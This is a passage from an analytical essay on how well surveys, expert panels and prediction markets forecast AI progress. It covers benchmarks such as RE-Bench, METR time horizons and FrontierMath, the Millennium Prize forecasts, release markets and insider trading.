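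One reason is that people who agree about benchmarks can still disagree about what they measure. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who co-founded the company Mechanize and expects human-level AI to take several decades. They disagree largely about whether high benchmark scores mean that AI is close to replacing human workers. RE-Bench has well-defined tasks with quick feedback, whereas a real research project can involve millions of lines of code and many tasks at once, so a score of 1.13 does not show that AI can do the work of a research team.

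### Problems in determining the results

Lifland chose the scoring method and had the final say on how the questions resolved, several of which required judgment. He also took the survey, but stayed anonymous on the leaderboard because of this role.

The RE-Bench question covered seven tasks, but the result of 1.13 is the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five. The tasks have very different ceilings, with estimates of the best achievable score ranging from 1.25 to 2.53. The average ceiling for all seven is 1.82. For five of them, it could be anywhere between 1.54 and 2.03, depending on which two are missing. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, had no RE-Bench score at all, and Epoch AI thinks that either might have beaten Gemini. The near-perfect forecast of 1.1 may therefore have been too low. (Some respondents forecast scores above 1.82, apparently without noticing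 the ceiling.)

Cybench had a smaller gap of the same kind. Cotra points out in Planned Obsolescence that Anthropic ran 39 of the 40 tasks and Claude solved 32 of them, or 82%. With the missing task, the score would have been 80% or 82.5%, so the forecast would have been much too low either way.

OSWorld's maintainers revised most of its tasks in July 2025 and later rewrote 10% of the instructions. Another 10% of the tasks use live data from the web. The starting score of 24.5%, the students' score of 72.4% and the final score of 72.6% therefore do not come from the same test, and they do not show that AI had just overtaken the students.

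The correction from 66.3% to 72.6% doubled the forecast's error from 6.3 points to 12.6. It also changed which bets won on Manifold, a site where people trade with play money. The market *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* resolved to the range from 70% to 80%, based on AI Digest's figure. With the earlier figure, it would have resolved to the range from 60% to 70%.

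OpenAI measured o3's starting FrontierMath score of about 25%, but the 40.7% result that decided the question came from Epoch AI's tests. Epoch AI's highest score for o3 was 18.7%. Respondents who extended the trend from 24% therefore started about five points too high, which could explain half of the later group's overestimate.

#### Attempts and costs

The organisers ruled out repeated attempts on SWE-bench Verified because a programmer at work cannot see the hidden tests that decide whether a solution is correct. On RE-Bench, however, the starting score came from the best of 128 half-hour attempts at each task. They accepted this score because the attempts cost less than paying a human expert to match it.

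An AI system's cost is hard to compare with people's when the system solves only some of the problems. Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* reproduces the survey's 2026 method for handling this. The organisers estimate what people would charge to solve each problem and rank the problems by that cost. If an AI system solves 60% of them, it may spend up to what people would charge for the cheapest 60%, plus the cost of the most expensive problem in that group for each problem the system fails.

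Suppose ten problems would cost $10, $20, $30 and so on up to $100 for people to solve. A system that solves six is allowed to spend $210 for the cheapest six and $60 for each of the four failures, or $450 in total. A score that costs more than this to achieve does not count. Companies often do not publish what their tests cost, so applying this rule can require guesswork, as it did with o3.

#### Changes to OpenAI's risk levels

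The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would reach "medium", a 65% chance that the rating for models' ability to act autonomously would do so, and a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would reach "high". A fourth question concerned persuasion, a category OpenAI dropped in April 2025 when it replaced its rating system.

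In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues wrote that the weapons question would have no clear answer because the new system defined the category differently. Epoch AI nevertheless lists it as a yes in its final table. Respondents had doubted that a model could give people with basic training meaningful help with such weapons, but Epoch AI judges that GPT-5.2 seems to have done so.

The group's median forecasts have a Brier score of 0.14 on the cybersecurity and autonomy questions alone. Including the weapons question raises the score to 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% every time.

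### Cotra's review of her own forecasts

Cotra registered her forecasts on 13 December 2024 and reviewed them a year later in Planned Obsolescence. Her forecasts were somewhat too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, where the o3 announcement made her forecast obsolete a week after she registered it. Her revenue forecast was far too low, partly because the survey's starting figure was out of date.

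Cotra had expected the reverse. People who follow AI often say that forecasters underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate how useful AI will be in practice, and she felt she had made both mistakes in earlier years, though she hadn't recorded any forecasts. Her third place also gives little indication of the direction of her errors, since a forecaster can be too high on most benchmarks and still beat almost everyone if the others are further off.

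### The 2026 edition

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project repeated the survey for 2026 and accepted answers until 25 January. The new questions include the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 37 benchmarks into one number, and the METR time horizon. Manifold opened markets on both using the survey's rules. Cotra also published forecasts on 14 January.

The table compares her medians with later evidence. The METR figures are for a 50% success rate, and the FrontierMath figures are for the three original difficulty levels, not the harder fourth level that Epoch AI added in 2025.

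| Measure | End of 2025 | Cotra's median for the end of 2026 | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 154 | 169 | 159 by 30 April |
| METR time horizon | 4 hours 49 minutes | 24 hours | 96% market chance in June of more than 20 hours in 2026 |
| FrontierMath | 40.7% | about 80% | 99% market chance in June of at least 80% in 2026 |

The index had been rising by 15.5 points a year, and Cotra's forecast of 169 continued that trend. The index also kept to the trend over the first four months, rising by five points. Other forecasters expected it to rise faster. The joint forecast of 143 Metaculus users for 30 April was 164, which implied a rise twice as large as the actual one. In April, Manifold's traders gave about a 73% chance that the index would reach at least 170 by the end of the year.

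Cotra's forecast for software tasks was soon too low. She had given only a 20% chance to a METR time horizon of more than about 40 hours. By early March, with ten months of the year left, Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) called the forecast much too conservative. Cotra was working at METR by then.

The June prices for the METR time horizon and FrontierMath come from Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?*, where traders were almost as sure that a system would score 80% on FrontierMath's fourth level. The later respondents in 2025 had expected a score of about 51% by December 2025, which was too high. The prices make that error look less serious, because if the record rose from 40.7% to 80% in the first half of 2026, it passed 51% within a couple of months of that date.

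#### A question about the rate of progress

The survey's METR question is about how quickly the time horizon is doubling, which confused some of the people betting on it. One trader in Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* expected a time horizon of 19 hours at the end of the year. That is 3.94 times the starting value of 4 hours 49 minutes, or 1.98 doublings in twelve months, so the doubling time would be about six months.

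The question uses a different method. The organisers take every model that set a record in the twelve months up to the latest record, plot the logarithm of its time horizon against its release date, and fit a straight line:

doubling time = ln(2) / slope

All the record models affect the slope, so two forecasters who agree about the final time horizon can expect different answers. Fitting a line reduces the effect of any one unusual measurement, but the fit also includes models from before the year in question. Early in 2026, a trader calculated that the answer would be 3.7 months if METR published no more measurements. The market's median in March was about 3.9 months, so traders expected progress to continue at almost the same pace.

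METR also changed its set of tasks, which raised the measured time horizons of models from late 2025. When the earlier points on the line are higher, later models need longer time horizons to produce the same slope. Forecasts made before the change were therefore partly about a measure that METR had since replaced.

#### Forecasts without a benchmark

Cotra also forecast, with about 80% confidence in each case, that AI would be able to do five practical tasks by the end of 2026 and would not be able to do five others. The first five included organising a child's birthday party and solving the hardest problem in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. The other five included organising a wedding for 100 guests and writing, from scratch, a paper good enough for a leading journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science.

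Such forecasts avoid the problem that a benchmark may not measure anything useful, but they are harder to check. In the summer of 2026, after AI systems had proved dozens of specialised theorems, Cotra decided that the forecast about the mathematics paper had clearly failed. When she scored all ten forecasts for Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she found that even this one was more ambiguous than she had assumed.

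## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel and the events of 2026

The respondents to the AI Digest survey were self-selected, and most expected fast progress. The Forecasting Research Institute instead selected 339 experts for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), looking for people policymakers would be likely to consult about AI. It has surveyed them about once a month since June 2025. By the end of 2026, several of the panel's forecasts for 2030 already looked too low.

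### Who is on the panel

The experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) include highly cited AI researchers, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. About 60 superforecasters and roughly a thousand members of the public answer the same questions. Most of the superforecasters finished in the top 2% of a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, and the rest earned the title on a public forecasting site. Both the tournament and the site dealt mainly with geopolitics.

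According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts took part in the second survey, in August and September 2025. Only 63 were computer scientists, while 97 worked at policy think tanks, 60 were economists and 57 worked in industry. This mix probably had little effect on the medians, because Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between these groups' forecasts.

On many questions about quantities, panelists give a median and the 25th and 75th percentiles of their forecast. They also explain their reasoning. Panelists spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and their explanations averaged 92 words. They disagreed widely. About half of the variation in the forecasts came from differences between panelists, and the rest came from each panelist's own uncertainty.

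The answers to some of the questions depend only on the panel's own opinions. For example, the institute asked what share of LEAP's experts would agree at the end of 2030 that AI systems still had certain serious weaknesses. The median expert forecast was 35% for hallucination, or stating false things as fact, and 55% for metacognition, a system's awareness of what it does and does not know. The institute can settle such questions with a survey, but a panelist does well by predicting colleagues' opinions, even if those opinions are wrong.

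### The METR time horizon at the end of 2026

In the eighth survey, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked respondents to forecast the longest METR time horizon, at an 80% success rate, that any system would reach by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The institute also asked when a system would reach eight hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the medians.

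| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest METR time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year in which a system reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a measurement of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. This was above the public's median forecast and 18 minutes below the experts', with almost eight months of the year left.

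The experts' two median forecasts imply that growth in the METR time horizon will slow sharply. The horizon would have to double about every seven months to rise from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours in December, but only about every two and a half to three years to then reach eight hours sometime in 2030. The two medians may come from different experts, but they suggest that few experts extended their short-term forecast at a constant rate. Even the short-term forecast was cautious, since METR's recent trend of doubling every four months would have led to more than six hours by December.

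The superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts on both questions, unlike in the 2022 tournament. Their average rating of AI's likely impact on society by 2040 also rose more between summer 2025 and spring 2026, by 0.39 points on a ten-point scale compared with 0.20 for the experts.

#### Later measurements

The 3.1-hour figure was still the latest record in August 2026, according to the update log in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR had not measured several newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Measuring a model usually takes at least one or two weeks, and METR does not try to cover every release.

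The newer models had also become too capable for the tests to measure fully. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model had solved. METR could not put an upper limit on its abilities without harder tasks. In November, METR (2026) described Claude Mythos 5.2 as substantially better than Fable 5.1, another recent Anthropic model, on tasks with checkable answers. A measurement of either Mythos 5 or Mythos 5.2 would therefore probably have exceeded all three of the panel's medians.

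On 20 November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR had added tasks that take people far longer, as well as more open-ended ones. The panelists had made their forecasts under the old set of tasks, so a result from the new set would not cleanly test those forecasts.

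*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) discusses an estimated METR time horizon of 26.7 hours for 1 September, almost eight times the experts' median. The estimate is a conversion from Epoch Capabilities Index scores rather than a direct measurement, and it would require about three doublings in the four months after METR added Mythos Preview.

Naam cites the estimate to criticise it. It is 133 times the central figure that OpenAI reported for tasks in its own work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). The panel's question concerns METR's benchmark, so these figures don't settle it, but they do show that a person could forecast the benchmark correctly and still be badly wrong about how long a task AI can handle in a real workplace.

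#### How exact the measurement is

METR has an AI system attempt more than a hundred software tasks, six times each. METR knows or estimates how long each task takes a human expert, and fits a curve that predicts the system's chance of success from that time. The METR time horizon at 80% success is the task length at which the curve predicts an 80% chance of success.

The curve is uncertain at long task lengths because there are few long tasks to fit it to. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR estimated about 12 hours at 50% success, but Planned Obsolescence gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

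The human times are another source of error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move the results by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the 3.1 hours could be anything from 1.3 to 7.1. The effect on the forecast is smaller, because the same error would have affected the starting value of 1.5 hours, and the rate of doubling hardly changed in any version of the analysis. Still, a difference of 18 minutes between a forecast and a result is too small to be much evidence of anyone's skill.

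### The Millennium Prize Problems

The Clay Mathematics Institute named seven unsolved problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for a solution to each. By 2025, mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. In LEAP's second survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that AI would solve one of the others, or substantially assist in solving it, by 2027, 2030 and 2040. These are the experts' answers:

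| Deadline | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3% | 10% | 20% | 45% |
| 2030 | 10% | 20% | 50% | 65% |
| 2040 | 30% | 60% | 81% | 95% |

Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. In September 2026, a year after the survey closed, AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. In November it proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

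#### Why some forecasts were high and others low

Many of the people with high forecasts relied on a January 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that DeepMind and a group of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, within "a year or year and a half". Press reports later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. Most people with low forecasts did not mention his statement or dismissed it as corporate publicity. One expert cited the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious. Hassabis's estimate was only about two months too early, although the solution came from OpenAI.

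The two sides also interpreted benchmarks differently. Those with high forecasts pointed to AI's gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad and its progress on FrontierMath. One mathematician on the other side objected that Olympiad problems take gifted students an afternoon and can be solved with known techniques, whereas someone can spend a whole career on a Millennium problem without success. Several people added that AI still solved fewer than 10% of the problems on FrontierMath's fourth and hardest level.

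This reflected a disagreement about what AI could learn. People with high forecasts thought gradual improvements to language models would be enough, especially when combined with proof-checking software and human mathematicians. They also noted that computers can check mathematical work, which makes it easier to train AI on mathematics. Some thought the Navier–Stokes problem was well suited to AI because AI could explore it numerically. Many people with low forecasts thought the problems required deep new concepts and perhaps an entirely new kind of AI system. One doubted that the usual training method, which rewards a model for correct answers, could take a model beyond human experts.

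The proofs of 2026 support the people who gave high forecasts on most of these points. But many people who gave low forecasts also made an argument about the rules for deciding whether somebody had solved a problem, and the proofs do not refute it.

#### The rules of the question

Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* is an interview with Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and co-author of the LEAP paper. Mayland explains that, under the rules, a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute recognises the solution. The institute requires publication in a qualifying outlet, at least two years' wait after publication, and general acceptance among mathematicians.

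If AI only assisted, a group of five mathematicians in the relevant field must also judge its part of the solution "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI". Some panelists interpreted "substantially assist" more broadly, counting any useful acceleration of human research.

Because of the two-year wait, a solution had to appear by the end of 2025 to count by the end of 2027. Mayland therefore gave only a 2% probability for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. A solution from September 2026 cannot meet the conditions before September 2028, so the 2027 question should resolve no even though AI has solved the problem.

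The 2030 question is still open as well. For it to resolve yes, the proof has to appear in a qualifying outlet by the end of 2028, and the Clay Institute must then act soon after the two-year waiting period ends. For the Poincaré conjecture, more than seven years passed between publication and the award. A similar delay would push recognition of the Navier–Stokes proof into late 2033.

The forecasts for 2027 rank in opposite order under the formal rules and under the plain meaning of the question. Under the formal rules, the experts' 10% gets a Brier score of 0.01 and Mayland's 2% gets 0.0004, so Mayland is ahead. Under the plain meaning, the proof counts at once, and the experts get 0.81 while Mayland gets 0.96, close to the worst possible score of 1. Mayland's forecast was good, but it mostly shows careful reading of the Clay Institute's regulations and gives very little information about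 AI.

The experts' 10% is harder to interpret. Anyone who applied the two-year rule should have given a forecast near zero, so the median expert had probably overlooked the rule or expected the judges to be flexible. Other experts gave low forecasts because of the rule. The median therefore mixes forecasts of mathematical progress with forecasts of an administrative process, as does the 20% by 2030.

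#### A comparison with base rates

Many of the low forecasters started from the problems' history, with one solution in 25 years. If solutions arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one within t years is

1 − e^(−t/25)

Mayland considered this rate too high because the problems are much older than the prize. Mayland estimated their average age at about 100 years. Seven problems at 100 years each make 700 years of work for one solution, so each of the remaining six would have about a 1 in 700 chance of being solved in a given year.

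| | By end of 2027 | By end of 2030 | By end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' median | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| One solution every 25 years | 9% | 19% | 46% |
| One solution per 700 problem-years | 2% | 4% | 12% |

For the first two deadlines, the experts' medians are almost the same as the simpler base rate. That rate includes solutions by anyone, even people working without AI, and does not account for the two-year wait. The match is partly a coincidence, since the experts who gave high forecasts mostly ignored base rates. But someone who knew nothing about AI could have made much the same short-term forecasts.

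#### What one unlikely event can show

If the judges did count the Navier–Stokes proof for 2027, an event that the median expert gave a 10% chance would have happened. This alone would not show bad calibration, since one in ten events given a 10% chance should happen.

The event would still be some evidence that the panel is poorly calibrated. One rival hypothesis is that things the panel gives 10% really happen 30% of the time. The event is three times as likely under this hypothesis as under good calibration, so someone who had thought the two equally likely should then give the rival 75%. The event can multiply a hypothesis's odds against good calibration by at most ten, because no probability can exceed 100%.

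Testing the panel's accuracy requires many such forecasts. If the panel gave 10% to each of 20 independent events, two should happen on average, and five or more would happen only about 4% of the time. Evaluators would also need to choose the 20 events in advance, because people discuss the Millennium forecast now that AI has solved a problem, but few people write about the events that the panel gave 10% and didn't happen.

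The proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not change the outcome, because the question needed only one solution. It does make it less likely that Navier–Stokes was an unusually easy problem, but the same rapid progress in AI probably led to both proofs, so the second adds less evidence than an independent result would.

One event can reveal more about the differences between panelists. On the plain reading, the experts who gave 45% for 2027 assigned 15 times as much probability to what happened as those who gave 3%. But this comparison is unfair to the second group if they were thinking of the two-year rule.

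#### Forecasts on other platforms

Other forecasters were not clearly more accurate than the panel, and their questions had different conditions. The Metaculus question *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, by clearthis and Caracoa, covered solutions before July 2025. The 73 forecasters gave this a 1% chance, and it did not happen.

isinlor (2020), in *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, left the date out and asked only who or what would solve the next one. In November 2025, the 230 forecasters gave AI a 38% chance. A related Metaculus question put the median date of the next solution, by people or AI, in September 2031, with a quarter of the probability before October 2028.

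Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) has stricter conditions, requiring AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. When 17 people had answered, the median was December 2035, with a 26.5% chance before 2030. By November 2025, with 20 forecasters, the median had moved six months earlier, to June 2035. In a group this small, one or two people could have caused that shift.

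Two small play-money markets whose titles differed only in capitalization also disagreed. In July 2025, the probability for the years 2025 to 2029 was 31% in *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* and 55% in *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* Both descriptions mention a formally accepted proof. Traders could have profited by betting on those years in the lower-priced market and against them in the higher-priced one, so the gap suggests that too few traders were paying attention for either price to be informative.

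### FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro

The panel's forecasts for these two benchmarks are easier to judge, because a score counts without a two-year wait. In the summer of 2025, the median expert expected AI to reach 75% on FrontierMath's three original levels by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 50%. About 23% of the experts had a median forecast of at least 90%. Murphy and colleagues treat that score as saturation, the point at which a benchmark is too easy to distinguish the best systems.

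The record score was 40.7% at the end of 2025, up about 17 points that year. To match the experts' forecast, it needed to rise by only about seven points a year from then on. By June 2026, traders on Manifold were almost certain that the score on these levels would reach at least 80% that year. If the traders were right, AI has passed the experts' median forecast four years early, and the public's median forecast was even less accurate.

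The error was clearer on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about it between 20 November and 20 December 2025. The median expert forecast a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, which guarantees that the question will resolve at 33% or higher. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

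A reader of that post pointed out that this involved only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. When the institute wrote the question, the four best models had solved one problem each, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 therefore added two to the number that AI could solve, which makes the jump look smaller than the rise from 7% to 33% for a single model.

The objection is fair as a comment on how much AI improved, but the panelists were forecasting the best single score. Their forecast of 14% amounted to about two problems out of 15.

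With so few problems, luck also matters. A model with a 20% chance of solving each problem would solve at least five of 15 (33%) about 16% of the time. The benchmark's problems change each quarter, and the question uses the best result on any set. Over four sets of 15, the same model would reach 33% at least once about half the time, and the chance is higher when several models compete. A panelist who correctly judged how good the models were but overlooked the effect of taking the maximum would have forecast too low a score.

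The institute's published comparisons of LEAP forecasts with outcomes concern individual benchmarks. It hopes to identify the panelists who are most accurate on benchmarks and then see what they predict on other questions. The forecasts differ enough to distinguish between panelists. For example, the median expert expected 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro by 2030, but a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60%.

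## Markets and yearly predictions on model releases and rankings

The expert panel's benchmark questions depend mostly on what AI systems can do. A release date also depends on whether and when a company decides to release a model it has already built. In August 2026, OpenAI said it had slowed the release of GPT-6, also called Astra, because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities, according to 商傳媒's *OpenAI新AI模型數週內問世？* (2026). The next month, Reuters reported that internal safety tests had led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor it had planned to release in October. People outside OpenAI could not see those tests, and some employees probably knew about the decision before the public did.

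Rankings also depend on companies' release decisions, because a leaderboard includes only the models that companies have made available by the day it is checked. A good forecast of a release or ranking may therefore come from technical judgment, close attention to company news, or a leak.

### How the markets work

On a prediction market, people buy and sell shares in an outcome. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) describes the usual form, in which a "yes" share pays 100 cents if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 70 cents implies a probability of 70%. Someone who thinks the chance is 80% expects to gain 10 cents per share, and their buying pushes the price up. Polymarket and Kalshi use real money, unlike Manifold.

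Polymarket's monthly "best AI model" markets settle on the Chatbot Arena scores at the end of the month. The rules in Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of October?* use the scores without "style control", a statistical correction for features such as an answer's length and formatting, which can influence users' votes. Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of September?* describes a similar market that uses the corrected scores. The correction can change the leader, so two markets with almost the same title can pay out on different companies.

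Kalshi has a market on a different leaderboard, the coding average of LiveBench, whose maintainers regularly rewrite the questions so that models can't memorise the answers. The market settles on the ranking at 10 a.m. Eastern Time on 31 December 2026. 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026) explains that traders can bet on nine companies, and that all nine contracts become worthless if any other company wins. An unlisted company could win, since in August a model from Abacus.AI, which had no Kalshi contract, was in fifth place, 3.5 points behind the leader. The nine prices should therefore add up to less than 100 cents, with the difference equal to the chance of an unlisted winner.

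Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led that ranking in August with 85.99 points, about two more than OpenAI's best model. Traders were paying almost 60 cents for Anthropic, but a panel of eight experts gave it a median probability of 35%, slightly below their 36.7% for OpenAI. Seven of the eight thought a change in the ranking would most likely come from a Codex version of GPT-5.6, an OpenAI programming model that did not exist yet. Much of the disagreement between traders and experts may therefore have been about OpenAI's release plans.

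Traders in release markets usually bet on whether a company will launch a named model by a deadline. Polymarket's contracts on GPT-6 settle according to the release date that OpenAI announces. A staged launch can make that date debatable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a release to a limited set of organisations on the first day and to paying customers over the following days, so the outcome of a market with a deadline in between could depend on which release counts. On Manifold, the user who writes a question usually also decides how it resolves.

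### Prices before the outcome

Measuring the accuracy of these markets would require prices from fixed times before many outcomes, such as a month before and a week before each. Nobody appears to have published such a collection for AI releases or rankings. The only available prices are a few that people happened to record. Mousterou (2025) posted the January 2025 prices for the best-model market on Hugging Face, and 吳 (2026), in *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場*, reported those for October 2026. The GPT-6 prices come from 商傳媒.

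| Polymarket question | Date of the price | Days before the deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model on 31 January 2025 | 3 January 2025 | 28 | Google 83%, OpenAI 13% |
| Best model on 31 October 2026 | 13 October 2026 | 18 | Google 70%, Anthropic 23% |
| GPT-6 released by 15 September 2026 | 19 August 2026 | 27 | 59% |
| GPT-6 released by 30 September 2026 | 19 August 2026 | 42 | 72% |

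Mousterou and 吳 both wrote before the outcome was known, so their figures show what traders expected but not how accurate the traders were. Even a full record of one month would reveal little about accuracy, since a company given an 83% chance should lose about one time in six.

A fair test would also compare the traders' forecasts with a simple rule that today's leader will still top the table at the end of the month. If leaders rarely change within four weeks, prices of 70% or 83% for the favourite could be worse forecasts than the rule. Some price changes look like reactions to launches. For example, Meta's probability for October 2026 rose from about 1.5% to 3.5% after it released a new family of models.

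The GPT-6 prices show how a deadline affects a forecast. On 19 August, traders gave a 59% chance to a release by 15 September and 72% to one by 30 September, which leaves 13% for the two weeks in between. If 15 September had passed without a release, the chance of one by 30 September should have fallen to about 32% (13% out of the remaining 41%). The price of a release market should therefore fall as time passes without an announcement, even if there is no bad news. In July, traders had put the chance of a release by 30 September at about 78%, so a month without a release and OpenAI's warning about hacking abilities had together lowered it by only six points.

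By the end of September, OpenAI had already planned and shelved GPT-6's successor, so it seems to have released GPT-6 before then. If so, the July price gets a Brier score of 0.05 and the August price 0.08. Both scores are good, but they cover only one model from one company.

The best record for GPT-5 is the last Metaculus forecast, which gave a probability of between 25% and 50% that OpenAI would announce the model by the day it did. This does not measure how accurate the forecasters would have been a month earlier.

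### AI against other subjects

There is more evidence on whole categories of questions, although the categories are broad. *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) reports Brier scores that the independent project Brier.fyi calculated from prices halfway through each market's life. The scores cover 259 Polymarket markets and 183 Kalshi markets that had close counterparts on other platforms.

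| Category | Polymarket | Kalshi |
|---|---|---|
| Science, technology and health | 0.103 | 0.192 |
| Elections and geopolitics | 0.163 | 0.161 |
| Economy | 0.125 | 0.073 |
| Sports | 0.252 | 0.336 |
| Other | 0.173 | 0.300 |
| All | 0.165 | 0.199 |

Science, technology and health was Polymarket's best category but was close to the average on Kalshi. These scores don't separate AI from medicine or space flight, and they come from only about 28 markets on Polymarket and 37 on Kalshi. If the scores of single markets typically vary by about 0.2, an average of 28 is uncertain by about 0.04, so luck could explain much of Polymarket's good result. Servan-Schreiber works for Hypermind, a competitor, but the comparison between categories does not obviously favour Hypermind.

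Calibration has been easier to study because it doesn't require matching questions. Servan-Schreiber found an average gap of two percentage points between prices and actual frequencies across more than 9,000 Polymarket markets on all subjects. The gap for AI markets could be far larger without changing the average much. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) breaks down calibration by subject but has no technology category. It puts technology launches under "Other" with celebrity events and internet memes, and that group makes up 42.5% of Polymarket's markets.

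Only Manifold has figures for AI specifically. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* covers the site's 100 most common topics and corrects the Brier score for how often the answer was yes:

skill = 1 − Brier score / (b(1 − b))

Here b is the share of a topic's questions that resolved yes. Forecasting b on every question gives a Brier score of b(1 − b) and a skill of 0, and perfect forecasts give a skill of 1.

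| Topic | Markets | Skill 3 days after opening | Skill at the midpoint | Skill 3 days before resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 4,215 | 0.165 | 0.312 | 0.637 |
| OpenAI | 1,314 | 0.230 | 0.402 | 0.683 |
| Language models | 316 | 0.113 | 0.323 | 0.667 |
| Technical AI timelines | 962 | 0.156 | 0.295 | 0.631 |
| Politics | 6,584 | 0.227 | 0.375 | 0.670 |
| Economics | 3,099 | 0.151 | 0.302 | 0.590 |
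| Sports | 3,412 | 0.169 | 0.287 | 0.517 |

On these figures, traders forecast AI about as well as economics and somewhat less well than politics. AI ranked 42nd of the 100 topics by skill three days after opening. Its skill of 0.312 at the midpoint corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.149, given that 31.8% of the questions resolved yes. Metaculus's community scored worse on AI, but on different questions and at different horizons.

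The analysis leaves out markets that lasted less than a week or attracted fewer than three traders, and nobody knows either fact when a market opens. After a reader pointed this out, the author acknowledged the flaw and planned to hide the post and redo the work. The midpoint has a similar problem, for both Manifold and Brier.fyi, because the timing of the forecast depends on the answer. For a market opened in January on whether a model will appear by December, the midpoint is in February if the model appears in March, but in summer if it never appears.

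Among Manifold markets that took a year to resolve, prices a few days after opening were hardly more informative than the overall share of markets that resolved yes. Early prices were also about eight percentage points too high on average. Some of that excess came from more than 6,000 markets on people's New Year's resolutions, so it may not apply to AI markets.

### Trading on inside information

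In February 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes the report at length. OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades, so it is unclear whether they concerned a release date.

The data company Unusual Whales examined Polymarket bets on events at OpenAI since March 2023 and flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts as suspicious. Several concerned the release dates of GPT-5, the video generator Sora and OpenAI's web browser. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched the browser, 13 accounts with no trading history bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome. *ForesightFlow* (2026), a paper on detecting leaks, also lists several OpenAI launches among episodes of suspicious trading.

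None of this proves that the traders had inside knowledge. Unusual Whales looked for signs such as a new account and a large bet, but a confident outsider can also open a new account and bet heavily. One person can also open many accounts. It would help to know how many new accounts placed large bets on the wrong date, since those bets attract no attention afterwards.

Estimates for Polymarket as a whole vary with the method. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) compares several:

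- Mitts and Ofir flagged 210,718 combinations of an account and a market, with total profits of $143 million, or about $680 each.
- Gómez-Cram and colleagues identified 1,950 accounts that may have traded on non-public information, about one in 900.

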